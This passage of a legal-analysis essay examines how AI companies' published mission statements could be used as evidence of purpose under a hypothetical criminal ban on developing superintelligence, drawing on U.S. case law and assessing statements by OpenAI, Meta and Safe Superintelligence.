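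A company could be liable even if its method had no chance of producing superintelligence, just as a pickpocket can be guilty of attempted theft when the pocket is empty. But the company's belief about its project would be harder to prove than a drug seller's intention. A drug seller knows what disease a medicine is supposed to treat, while researchers may sincerely disagree about what superintelligence is and whether their own project could lead to it. A jury would therefore need to know what the speaker believed the machine would be able to do.

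## Old statements, rewritten statements and the need for corroboration

A jury would also have to consider when the company made its statement. OpenAI published its charter in 2018, and Altman named superintelligence as the company's aim in January 2025, years before any ban could take effect. A prosecutor who quoted either statement would be relying on plans that were legal at the time, and the company might have rewritten its mission since.

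### Statements from before the ban

The U.S. Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were legal at the time. Using an old statement as evidence doesn't break this rule. The crime would be developing superintelligence after the ban took effect, and the statement would only help show what the company was trying to do.

A project that began before the ban and continued after it is a harder case. Prosecutors charged Glenn Marcus with forced labour and sex trafficking between January 1999 and October 2001, but Congress did not create the offences until October 2000. The jury heard evidence from the whole period, and the judge did not tell jurors when the law took effect. In *USA v. Marcus* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the forced-labour conviction because Marcus had behaved in much the same way before and after that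 date. It threw out the sex-trafficking conviction because the conduct behind it had changed, so the jury might have relied on the earlier acts.

Marcus also complained that evidence of conduct that "violated no law at the time" had dominated his trial. The Second Circuit rejected this argument for the forced-labour charge because prosecutors had plenty of evidence from after the law took effect. A conviction for a continuing offence is constitutional if it rests at least partly on conduct after enactment, according to *United States v. Glenn Marcus*, a case summary by the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC). The judge in a superintelligence case could avoid Marcus's problem by telling jurors to convict only for work done after the ban. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides United States v. Marcus* notes that such an instruction might have removed the risk in his trial.

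A prosecutor might also want to describe the company's training runs from before the ban. Rule 404(b), in the text published by the House Judiciary Committee, forbids using a person's other acts to show bad character, but allows them as evidence of "intent", "preparation" or "plan". The prosecutor could therefore argue that a 2025 run was the first stage of the project at issue, but not that the company is inclined to break bans because it once pursued superintelligence.

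### How a statement loses weight

A company's statement from before a ban on superintelligence shows what it wanted when that aim was legal. The prosecutor would need evidence that the company kept the aim after the ban, such as the same team continuing the same project with the same budget. Similarly, if a woman told friends in 2006 that she smoked in her local pub every Friday, her remark would be poor evidence that she smoked there in August 2007, a month after England banned it, because most smokers obeyed the ban.

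Companies also change their aims without legislation prompting them to. If one AI company in ten changed its main aim each year (an invented figure), about 81% would still have the same aim two years after announcing it. Only about 39% would still have it after nine years, the gap between OpenAI's charter and a trial about events in 2027. Nobody knows the real rate, but the example shows why a prosecutor would look for the most recent repetition of a statement instead of the most famous version.

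Changes of leadership matter most when the prosecution relies on one person's intentions. Sutskever co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 description of superintelligence and later left to start a competitor. His departure barely weakens the description as evidence against OpenAI, because his co-authors, Altman and Brockman, stayed. A newly hired chief executive could more plausibly say that an old charter recorded somebody else's ambitions, but the prosecutor would ask what she had changed since arriving.

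A change of plan can weaken an old statement as evidence of a company's purpose, even if its leaders stay. Sutskever gave a small example when he answered "Maybe" to Patel's question about whether Safe Superintelligence would still go straight for its goal. A company that had closed its superintelligence team and moved the researchers to medical software would have a much stronger argument that its old mission statement no longer described its purpose.

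### Leaving the page online

If a company leaves its mission statement on its website after a ban, a prosecutor might argue that it repeats the statement every day. Defamation law generally doesn't count this as repetition. In *Firth v. State of New York* (2002), the state's highest court held that leaving a report online did not republish it, so the time limit for suing ran from the first posting. But that rule exists to protect publishers from endless lawsuits, and it wouldn't prevent a jury from inferring that a company still meant what its website said.

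How strongly a statement supports an inference about a company's current purpose depends on the kind of page it appears on. Altman's January 2025 post has a date on it, so a reader two years later would take it as his view at the time. An undated page headed "Our mission" and written in the present tense describes the company as it is now. That page would be even better evidence if there were signs that someone responsible had reread it after the ban, such as an edit to the next paragraph or a link from a new job advertisement.

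A statement is most clearly fresh when somebody has to issue it again, as with a charity's annual tax return or a press release dated after enactment.

OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish its charter, so if the company left the charter online after a ban, it might only be keeping that agreement. A prosecutor would have stronger evidence if someone at the company used the charter voluntarily, such as a manager quoting it to explain why a project should get more computers.

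### When an admission needs support

American courts are wary of convicting people on their own words alone. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), a businessman had supplied goggles for Air Force survival kits, and a government employee had helped get them approved after they were first rejected. The businessman told the FBI that he had given the employee $1,000 and later $200, but said the money was a loan. The U.S. Supreme Court held that when a defendant admits a fact essential to the charge after the crime, the admission cannot support a conviction without corroboration, meaning independent evidence of what was admitted.

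The required corroboration is modest. Prosecutors need "substantial independent evidence" that the statement is trustworthy, but it doesn't have to prove the whole crime. In *Opper*, prosecutors had records of a long-distance call, a $1,000 cheque and the employee's plane ticket, which supported the admission about the payment. They proved separately that the employee had helped with the goggles, and the Court upheld the conviction.

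The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to tax evasion in a companion case, *Smith v. United States*. Smith had given investigators a signed list of his assets, and prosecutors used it to argue that his wealth had grown much faster than his declared income. The rule had originally required proof, such as a dead body, that somebody had committed a violent crime. Tax evasion leaves no comparable evidence, but the Court decided to protect defendants in those cases too. An unfinished superintelligence project would probably be similar, since a data centre doesn't by itself show that anyone has committed a crime.

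Smith's spending provided one form of corroboration. He and his wife had 14 accounts at 12 banks and bought property, a $37,000 annuity and a $3,750 mink coat. Over the same years, his declared income exceeded his living expenses by less than $3,000.

In *Warszower v. United States* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that statements made before a crime need no corroboration, unlike confessions made afterward. Warszower had told American officials in 1914, 1917 and 1932 that he came from Russia. In 1936 he obtained a passport by claiming he was born in Atlantic City, and the following year he used it to enter the country. The Court reasoned that his earlier statements had "none of the inherent weaknesses of confessions or admissions after the fact". A person under investigation may confess falsely from fear or confusion, but Warszower had spoken years before anyone suspected him of passport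 fraud.

That ruling lets a case go to the jury, but the jury does not have to convict. The U.S. Supreme Court thought jurors might well be unconvinced if earlier contradictory statements were the only proof that a later one was false. (English law has no general corroboration rule for confessions, so a prosecutor in London would face fewer formal obstacles.)

### Before the crime or during it

Judged only by its date, a mission statement published before a ban falls under *Warszower*. But Warszower had told officials a fact about his past that he had little reason to invent, whereas a company describing its future has several reasons to exaggerate, including recruitment and fundraising. A court could hold that the law requires no corroboration of the mission statement and still consider it weak evidence.

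A statement published after the ban, while the project continues, does not fit neatly under either *Warszower* or *Opper*, because the company would be making it during the alleged crime. The First Circuit noted in *U.S. v. O'Connell* (1983) that courts had split over such statements. Prosecutors there argued that *Opper* covered only admissions made to government agents after a crime was complete. The defendants, an airport cargo handler and his friend, had talked about stolen jewellery in front of the friend's girlfriend. The judges saw no need to resolve the dispute because she had also seen $21,000 wrapped in foil in the refrigerator, which was enough corroboration.

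The Second Circuit's *United States of America, Appellee, v. Ewan Bryce* (2000) gives a more useful test. Federal agents recorded Bryce offering cocaine at $22,500 a kilogram and saying he had already sold several kilograms. They found no cocaine or buyer from the two days in the charge, and the meetings he arranged apparently never took place. He might have been hoping to find a supplier once he had a customer. The majority held that words spoken during an alleged crime can support a conviction on their own only if their nature and context make them reliable enough to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It found that Bryce's words were not reliable enough and reversed his conviction for possessing and distributing cocaine on those dates.

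Some AI start-ups may resemble Bryce. A founder with six employees and a rented copy of someone else's model could tell investors that the company is building superintelligence, hoping that their money will make it true. The Second Circuit listed "self-promotion" among the reasons that admissions can be unreliable, and a court using its test would want to see some actual development. (Bryce's conspiracy conviction stood, but he had not challenged the evidence for it, so the case doesn't show that talk alone proves a conspiracy.)

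The dispute would seldom decide a case against a large company, because its computers and staff would provide at least some independent evidence. The corroboration rule would matter more if an executive told investigators after a project had ended that it had been a superintelligence project. That would be close to the facts of *Opper*, and the prosecutor would certainly need to corroborate that statement. Any attempt charge would also require proof of a substantial step.

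The best corroboration would be conduct that is easier to explain if the company wants superintelligence than if it does not. A training run might be far larger than the company's products could justify, or might reward a model for improving AI research. The company might hire researchers for a team with no product and pay them bonuses when a system outperforms experts in another field. It might also take computers away from paying customers to run automated research, and continue even after they complained. Ordinary hiring and bigger data centres would add little, because a successful chatbot company would need both. Internal documents could explain ambiguous conduct, but they would be a separate source of proof.

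### When a company rewrites its mission

Suppose Congress bans superintelligence and, a week later, a company deletes "AGI" from its mission statement. The company now says on its website that it builds "useful AI for everyone". The timing strongly suggests that the ban caused the change, but it doesn't show whether the company's aims have changed. The company may have given up AGI, it may be choosing its words more carefully on legal advice, or it may be hiding an aim it still has.

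All three explanations predict the same deletion, so the deletion alone cannot distinguish them. Other evidence could.

| Explanation | What the company would probably do | What it would probably tell its staff |
|---|---|---|
| It has given up the aim | cancel long-term runs and reassign researchers | the plan has changed |
| It is being legally cautious | continue work that its lawyers consider legal | avoid a word that outsiders might misread |
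| It is concealing the aim | continue the forbidden work, perhaps under a new name | keep the old goal but stop writing it down |

The middle explanation may be the most common. The early summary of the American bill defined superintelligence broadly enough to cover systems that only match people, so a company building ordinary assistants would have a good reason to drop "AGI". An earlier draft of the new wording would help date the decision. If the company had planned the change for months as part of a rebranding, the change might be unrelated to the ban.

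The company's statements to other audiences would also matter. A company that removed "AGI" from its website but kept promising it to investors would struggle to claim that its aim had changed. Prosecutors might never see the lawyers' advice on the new wording, because lawyer-client communications are normally privileged. The privilege doesn't protect a client who used the advice to commit or conceal a crime, but a judge would first need evidence of that, and a request for safer wording is not enough.

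If the company really abandoned its project when the ban took effect, it would have committed no crime under a ban on later development. If it continued for several months and then stopped, it might raise the Model Penal Code's defence of renunciation, which covers a complete and voluntary abandonment of an attempt. Stopping because the police are getting close does not count as voluntary under the Code. Several federal appeals courts have refused to recognise the defence once a person has taken a substantial step towards the crime.

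### Whether Rule 407 would keep the change out

The company might ask the judge to exclude evidence of the deletion under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which covers later remedial measures. If a shopkeeper repairs a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove that the shopkeeper was negligent. The drafters' notes, reprinted in the US Code's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010), say that a repair is not really an admission of fault and that people should not be discouraged from making things safer. They cite a Victorian judge, Baron Bramwell, who denied that people were foolish before just because they have since learned better.

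Courts have extended the rule to websites. Frank Reynolds joined a master's programme at the University of Pennsylvania in 2002 and later sued the university, claiming it had promised he would count as a graduate of Wharton, its business school. In November 2003 the programme's website said that its alumni had the full advantages of being Wharton alumni. By January 2004 it called them, in effect, "honorary" members of the Wharton network. In *Reynolds v. University of Pennsylvania* (2012), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the jury should not hear about the revision, because admitting it would discourage organisations from clarifying what they offer.

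The Third Circuit read the rule broadly. It applied the phrase "culpable conduct" to breaches of contract as well as accidents. It also refused to let Reynolds's lawyer use the new page to contradict a university witness, because the lawyer had tried to provoke the contradiction himself.

Even so, an AI company would probably fail, because Rule 407 covers measures that would have made "an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur". The university's old wording had allegedly caused the confusion that Reynolds sued over, so clearer wording might have prevented it. Deleting "AGI" from a web page would not make a training run less likely to produce superintelligence. There might also be no earlier injury, since a ban on development is meant to apply before anyone gets hurt.

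The company would have a better argument if it had cancelled a dangerous run after an accident. That would be a real safety measure, and a judge might refuse to let prosecutors present the cancellation as proof of guilt. They could still use it to show something else, such as who controlled the project if the company disputed that.

It is also unclear how well Rule 407 fits a criminal trial. New York State Courts' *Subsequent Remedial Measures*, a guide to that state's evidence law, limits the exclusion to civil proceedings. Rule 407 has no such limit, but it refers to negligence, defective products and warnings, which come up mostly in civil suits. If the rule did not apply, the company could still argue under Rule 403 that evidence of the deletion would mislead the jury more than help it.

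The original wording would be admissible even if the change were excluded, because Rule 407 covers only later measures. A company that got the change excluded might therefore leave the jury with the old mission and no sign that it had been withdrawn. Many defendants would want the jury to hear about the change if they could show that their work had changed too.

### OpenAI's principles of April 2026

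On 26 April 2026, just before jury selection in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI published *Our principles*, by Altman (2026). It keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and adds five principles, including democratisation and resilience. No ban on superintelligence was in force, so this example only illustrates how little the timing of a statement can prove.

Desmarais (2026) compared OpenAI's new principles with its 2018 charter in a Euronews article, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. She concluded that OpenAI now put less emphasis on AGI and more on distributing its technology widely. She also noted that the new principles omitted the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project.

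*Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* (Harvey, 2026) connects the principles to three events: an update to OpenAI's safety framework two weeks earlier, a critical New Yorker investigation, and Altman's apology the day before to Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where a gunman whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned carried out a mass shooting. The article discusses the timing at length but doesn't mention the trial, although someone who knew the trial dates might suspect that OpenAI was preparing for the jury. The principles came out close to all of these events, and nothing public shows which of them, if any, prompted the document.

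The text doesn't clearly abandon the old aim either. Altman wrote that OpenAI might need to work with "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further, and the word "other" suggests he still considered OpenAI one of them. The missing promise remains in the charter, which OpenAI must keep publishing. Altman also gave an innocent explanation for conduct that a prosecutor might cite as corroboration, saying that OpenAI was buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" because it believed in universal prosperity.

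Altman wrote that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", a promise that could make later changes easier to interpret. If the company deleted "AGI" after a ban and explained why, a court could compare the explanation with its conduct. If it gave none, a prosecutor would quote the promise against it.

### Whether the law would reward silence

If mission statements can be used as evidence, companies might stop telling the public what they hope to build. This concern is unlikely to persuade a judge on free-speech grounds, but it is still a reason to hesitate before relying on the statements. Prosecutors could quote a company that announces it wants superintelligence, but not a secretive competitor with the same aim, so the ban would fall hardest on the most candid developers.

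Silence would come too late for companies that exist now, because archives, newspapers, tax authorities and courts would still hold copies of their statements even if the companies edited their websites. Prosecutors could also still use evidence from the training runs, the budgets and the people who worked on them. The corroboration rule reduces the advantage of silence a little further, because it gives investigators a reason to look for such evidence even when a company has been frank.

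A company that stayed silent about its goal would also struggle to hire scarce researchers and raise billions of dollars. It has to tell some people what it is trying to build, and those people can testify.

The objection is much stronger for a company founded after the ban, which would have made no earlier statements and could be careful about what it said from its first day. Old statements about other companies' aims would not help to convict it. Legislators could require developers to state their aims when they apply for a licence, as the American bill's charter system might allow. Lying to a federal agency about something that matters to its decision is already a crime, so such a company would have to answer truthfully, risk prosecution for a false statement, or operate without a licence.

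## A worked assessment of three companies' statements

The statements are tested against the hypothetical offence below because a fixed offence is easier to apply than two bills that may still change.

> A person commits an offence if, with the purpose of creating an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, the person takes a substantial step towards creating such a system.

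The hypothetical offence would be harder to prove than one under the American bill. Sanders and Casar's early summary covers systems that "match" people, and the introduced bill reportedly punishes recklessness. A company that only foresaw superintelligence, or that wanted only to match people, would not commit the hypothetical offence. But the offence has no exception for safe systems, and a company could commit it without succeeding in building superintelligence.

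Suppose the law took effect on 1 January 2027, and prosecutors charged OpenAI, Meta and Safe Superintelligence, each over a large training run it started later that month. This section assesses how much the companies' published statements would prove. The runs are hypothetical, and nothing here is a finding that any real company has broken a law or plans to.

| Check | OpenAI | Meta | Safe Superintelligence |
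|---|---|---|---|
| Main statement | Altman's aim of "superintelligence in the true sense" | Meta "is building personal superintelligence" | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" |
| Does its meaning match the offence? | closely, going by a description Altman co-wrote in 2023 | closely, if Zuckerberg's definition for investors applies | probably, though the company has never defined the word |
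| Is it admissible against the company? | yes, even from a personal blog | yes | yes |
| How specific is it? | an aim but no project | a list of products | a single product |
| How old is it in January 2027? | two years | five months | two and a half years, but repeated six months earlier |
| Does conduct support it? | partly, but ChatGPT also explains the spending | partly, but Meta's apps also explain the spending | yes, and no product offers another explanation |

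### OpenAI

A prosecutor might begin with the two verbs in OpenAI's charter:

> OpenAI used the word "build" in the sentence right after the one containing "ensure", the word the defence wants you to remember. It also wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It meant to do the work itself, not just supervise other people's. In January 2025 its chief executive wrote that its aim was moving beyond AGI, to "superintelligence in the true sense". In 2023 he had helped to describe superintelligence as AI that could exceed experts in most domains. You can compare that description with the words of the offence.

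The defence might answer:

> The prosecutor has combined a verb from OpenAI's 2018 charter with the word "superintelligence", which comes from 2025. The charter is about AGI and never mentions superintelligence. In 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "beginning to turn" towards superintelligence, but he named no project. In April 2026 he said the goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and that OpenAI buys so many computers to spread prosperity. Nothing connects January's run with anything except the next version of ChatGPT.

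The defence is right that the charter concerns AGI. Altman's 2025 post deserves more weight, because he named superintelligence as the aim.

The hearsay rule might exclude the April 2026 text, unless the exception for a speaker's present plans covered the stated goal. Even if the text were admitted, its context would weaken its value to the defence. Just before stating the goal, Altman said he preferred a future in which people hold power more widely to one in which a few companies control superintelligence. A juror could reasonably conclude that the "truly general AI" he wanted to distribute was superintelligence.

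OpenAI's statements would therefore carry moderate weight. They make the purpose plausible and would give investigators good reason to ask for research records. But they would not prove beyond reasonable doubt what OpenAI wanted from one training run two years after Altman's post, because a company that sells ChatGPT has an ordinary reason to train a better model.

### Meta

The name "Meta Superintelligence Labs" is weak evidence for a prosecutor, because Zuckerberg gave it to a division that includes Meta's AI product teams. The rest of his June 2025 memo, as published by Fortune, is more useful. He wrote that Meta was "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world", and that new researchers and a "parallel approach to model development" would help it do so. This connects the new lab to the goal of superintelligence, but it also connects Meta's continuing work on Llama, which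 powered an ordinary assistant, to the same goal.

The prosecutor would probably rely on Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026:

> Meta's statements are evidence of its purpose even without the name of the division. Five months before this run, Meta announced that it "is building personal superintelligence". Zuckerberg had already told investors that superintelligence meant AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, and the offence requires only "most domains". The defence will show you the agent that plans his daughter's baking, but in the same list he promised everyone a tutor "with a PhD in every subject", which no human has. He also wanted enough computing power for AI to improve itself, which planning her baking does not require.

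Meta's lawyers would bring the jury back to the products:

> The people who work on WhatsApp's assistant belong to Meta Superintelligence Labs. When Zuckerberg created the division, the only target he set for its new lab was to reach the frontier, where Meta's competitors already were. In the essay he promised a "superintelligent learning assistant" that would teach languages and hobbies. Companies use adjectives like "superintelligent" to sell things. His statement about self-improvement applies "once AI systems can autonomously improve themselves", and the prosecutor has not shown you a Meta system that can.

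The division's name is almost worthless as evidence. The essay deserves a good deal of weight because it is recent, Meta published it as a company, and "is building" describes work in progress. The line about a tutor with every PhD describes an ability far broader than any person's. It sounds like advertising, but it is consistent with what Zuckerberg told investors, whom he had legal reasons not to mislead.

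The weak point is the connection between the essay and the run. Fortune reported that Meta planned to spend more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2023, when it spent $28 billion. A company might spend that much to pursue superintelligence or to improve an assistant with a billion users. The essay would be strong evidence of Meta's purpose if January's run came from the small new lab and trained a model to improve AI research, but it would prove very little if the run produced the next assistant for Instagram.

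### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence's name is better evidence than the name of Meta's division because, as Hetzner reported, the founders chose it to reflect the company's purpose. A prosecutor could also use two posts from July 2026, when Nvidia invested in the company. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes both.

This company promised "one goal and one product", with "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". It sells nothing, so it has kept that promise. In November 2025 Sutskever said the company had enough computing power to prove that its ideas were right. Eight months later the company announced that "our research is worth scaling" and that it would have ten times as much computing power within a year. Sutskever added, "Time to scale that SSI"; the company's website uses SSI as short for safe superintelligence.

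The defence could reply:

> The prosecutor keeps leaving out the word "safe". The goal was a safe superintelligence, and the founders promised to keep safety ahead of capability. When Patel asked whether the company would still go straight for superintelligence, Sutskever said, "Maybe." Asked how it would make money, he said that for now "we just focus on the research". "SSI" is also the company's name, and companies scale all the time. You have not seen one internal document in which anyone explains what January's run was for.

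The branding defence is weakest for Safe Superintelligence, which Dina reports has no product and no revenue. OpenAI and Meta can argue that "superintelligence" is a grand name for products people already use, but it is hard to say what Safe Superintelligence would be using the word to brand.

The word "safe" may make the company's aim conditional, and lawyers dispute when a condition prevents an aim from counting as a criminal purpose. This condition probably wouldn't, because the hypothetical offence covers safe systems too. It would help the company more in arguing that it had not yet taken a substantial step, which the charge also requires. If the founders meant to build superintelligence only after solving safety, January's run might have been an experiment to find out whether they could solve it.

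For that reason, the July 2026 announcement could matter more than the founding statement. Sutskever told Patel that testing a new idea doesn't need the most computing power in the world, but that having much more helps in building the best system. When the company said its research was ready to scale, it was arguably moving from testing to building. A defence expert could answer that researchers often scale up an idea only to see whether it still works.

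Sutskever's description of a superintelligence that learns its jobs after release would be less of a problem for the prosecutor here than under a ban on finished systems. The prosecutor would only have to show that the company wanted the model to exceed human performance eventually and that the training run was a substantial step toward that, not that the model already did so when training ended.

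This statement deserves the most weight of the three. If jurors believed that the founders meant what they published and had not changed their minds, they could find the purpose with little further evidence, and the parties would mostly argue about the run. Daniel Gross, a co-founder, might be a useful witness. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (FutureSearch, 2026) reports that he left in June 2025 for Meta's superintelligence lab, so he could tell the jury what people at both companies meant by "superintelligence".

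### How far a statement should move a jury

Some invented numbers show why the same word can be much stronger evidence from one company than from another. Suppose there are 200 AI companies and half have the prohibited purpose, so the probability that a given company has it starts at 50%. Of the 100 with the purpose, 90 say publicly that they are building superintelligence. Of the 100 without it, 30 say the same, perhaps to impress investors. Of the 120 companies that make the statement, 90 have the purpose, so the statement raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

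If the word becomes fashionable, and 80 of the 100 companies without the purpose use it too, then only 90 of the 170 companies using the word have the purpose. The probability that a company using it has the purpose is about 53%, hardly higher than before the company used the word. The name of Meta's division is probably close to this second case, since a company could easily use it for a group that makes chatbots. Safe Superintelligence's promise to make nothing else is closer to the first case, or even stronger evidence, because few companies without the purpose would give up every other product to impress investors.

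The starting odds also matter. If only 20 of the 200 companies had the purpose, the first set of percentages would give 18 companies that made the statement and had the purpose, and 54 that made it without having the purpose. The probability that a company making the statement had the purpose would then be 25%.

In the first example, companies with the purpose are three times as likely to make the statement as companies without it (90% against 30%), so the statement raises the odds that a company has the purpose from even to 3 to 1. A second statement would triple the odds again only if it were independent, meaning that a company without the purpose would be no more likely to make the second statement if it had already made the first. Three independent statements would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

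A jury could easily reach that figure by mistake with Safe Superintelligence, by counting copies of one statement as separate evidence. The company's line about "one goal and one product" appears on its own website, on the site of its investor Sequoia Capital, and in a profile for jobseekers, Built In's *Safe Superintelligence*. The wording is almost identical in all three, so the investor and the jobs site evidently copied it from the company. They would probably have done so whether or not it was true. Once the jury knows about the original, the copies add no further evidence, and the odds remain 3 to 1.

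A company's repetition of its own statement can fall somewhere in between. Safe Superintelligence used the same phrase in its joint release with Nvidia in July 2026, two years after the original. This adds some evidence, because somebody had a chance to change the text and didn't. Suppose 90% of companies that still had the purpose would reuse an old description of themselves, and 60% of companies without it would reuse one out of habit. The repetition would then multiply the odds by 1.5, giving 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

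Conduct can add much more. Suppose that half the companies with the purpose start a training run that their products can't explain, and only 5% of the others do. If those rates hold regardless of what the companies have said, evidence of such a run multiplies the odds that a company has the purpose by ten. That raises the odds from 3 to 1, based on the original statement, to 30 to 1, or about 97%.

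Courts do not ask juries to calculate in this way. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a Los Angeles prosecutor tried to identify a pair of robbers by multiplying invented probabilities for their features, treating even a beard and a moustache as independent. He calculated a one in 12 million chance that a random couple would match. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because nothing supported his figures or the assumption of independence. English judges have also objected to teaching jurors the formula behind such calculations. The arithmetic is still a useful check for a lawyer preparing a case, because the lawyer has to ask how often an innocent company would have said the same thing.

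### Common errors on each side

Prosecutors are likely to overstate what a mission statement proves:

- They may quote half a sentence. OpenAI's promise to "attempt to directly build" AGI continues with its willingness to help others do it instead, and the defence could insist that the jury hear the rest.
- They may combine documents, so that a promise to build AGI and a later remark about superintelligence become a promise to build superintelligence.
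- They may treat a unit's name as a plan. A plan would say what the unit was going to do, when, and with which computers.
- They may quote a reporter's summary as the company's words. Fortune's summary of the Meta memo gave the "explicit aim" as to "build" personal superintelligence and added a definition of the word. Zuckerberg had written "build towards" and defined nothing. (Fortune disclosed that it used generative AI to help draft the story, which is another reason to quote the memo itself.)
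- They may count copies as separate admissions.

Defence lawyers are more likely to treat a gap in the evidence as proof of innocence:

- They may treat vagueness as innocence. If companies with and without the purpose are equally likely to promise to "build AI responsibly", the promise leaves the odds exactly where they were. It doesn't make the purpose any less likely.
- They may stop reading at "ensure", although OpenAI explained in the next sentence how it meant to pursue its mission.
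- They may treat "safe" as a denial. A company that wants a safe superintelligence still wants a superintelligence.
- They may treat a lawful product as an alibi. Meta could improve its assistant and pursue superintelligence in the same data centre, and could use the profits from one to pay for the other.
- They may present a change of route as a change of goal. Sutskever's "Maybe" was about whether to release other systems first.

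Either side can also get the dates wrong. FutureSearch's timeline dates Sutskever's softer account of his plans to July 2026, apparently by mistake, since he gave it to Patel in November 2025. A jury given the wrong date would not realise that the company repeated its "one goal" months after his "Maybe".
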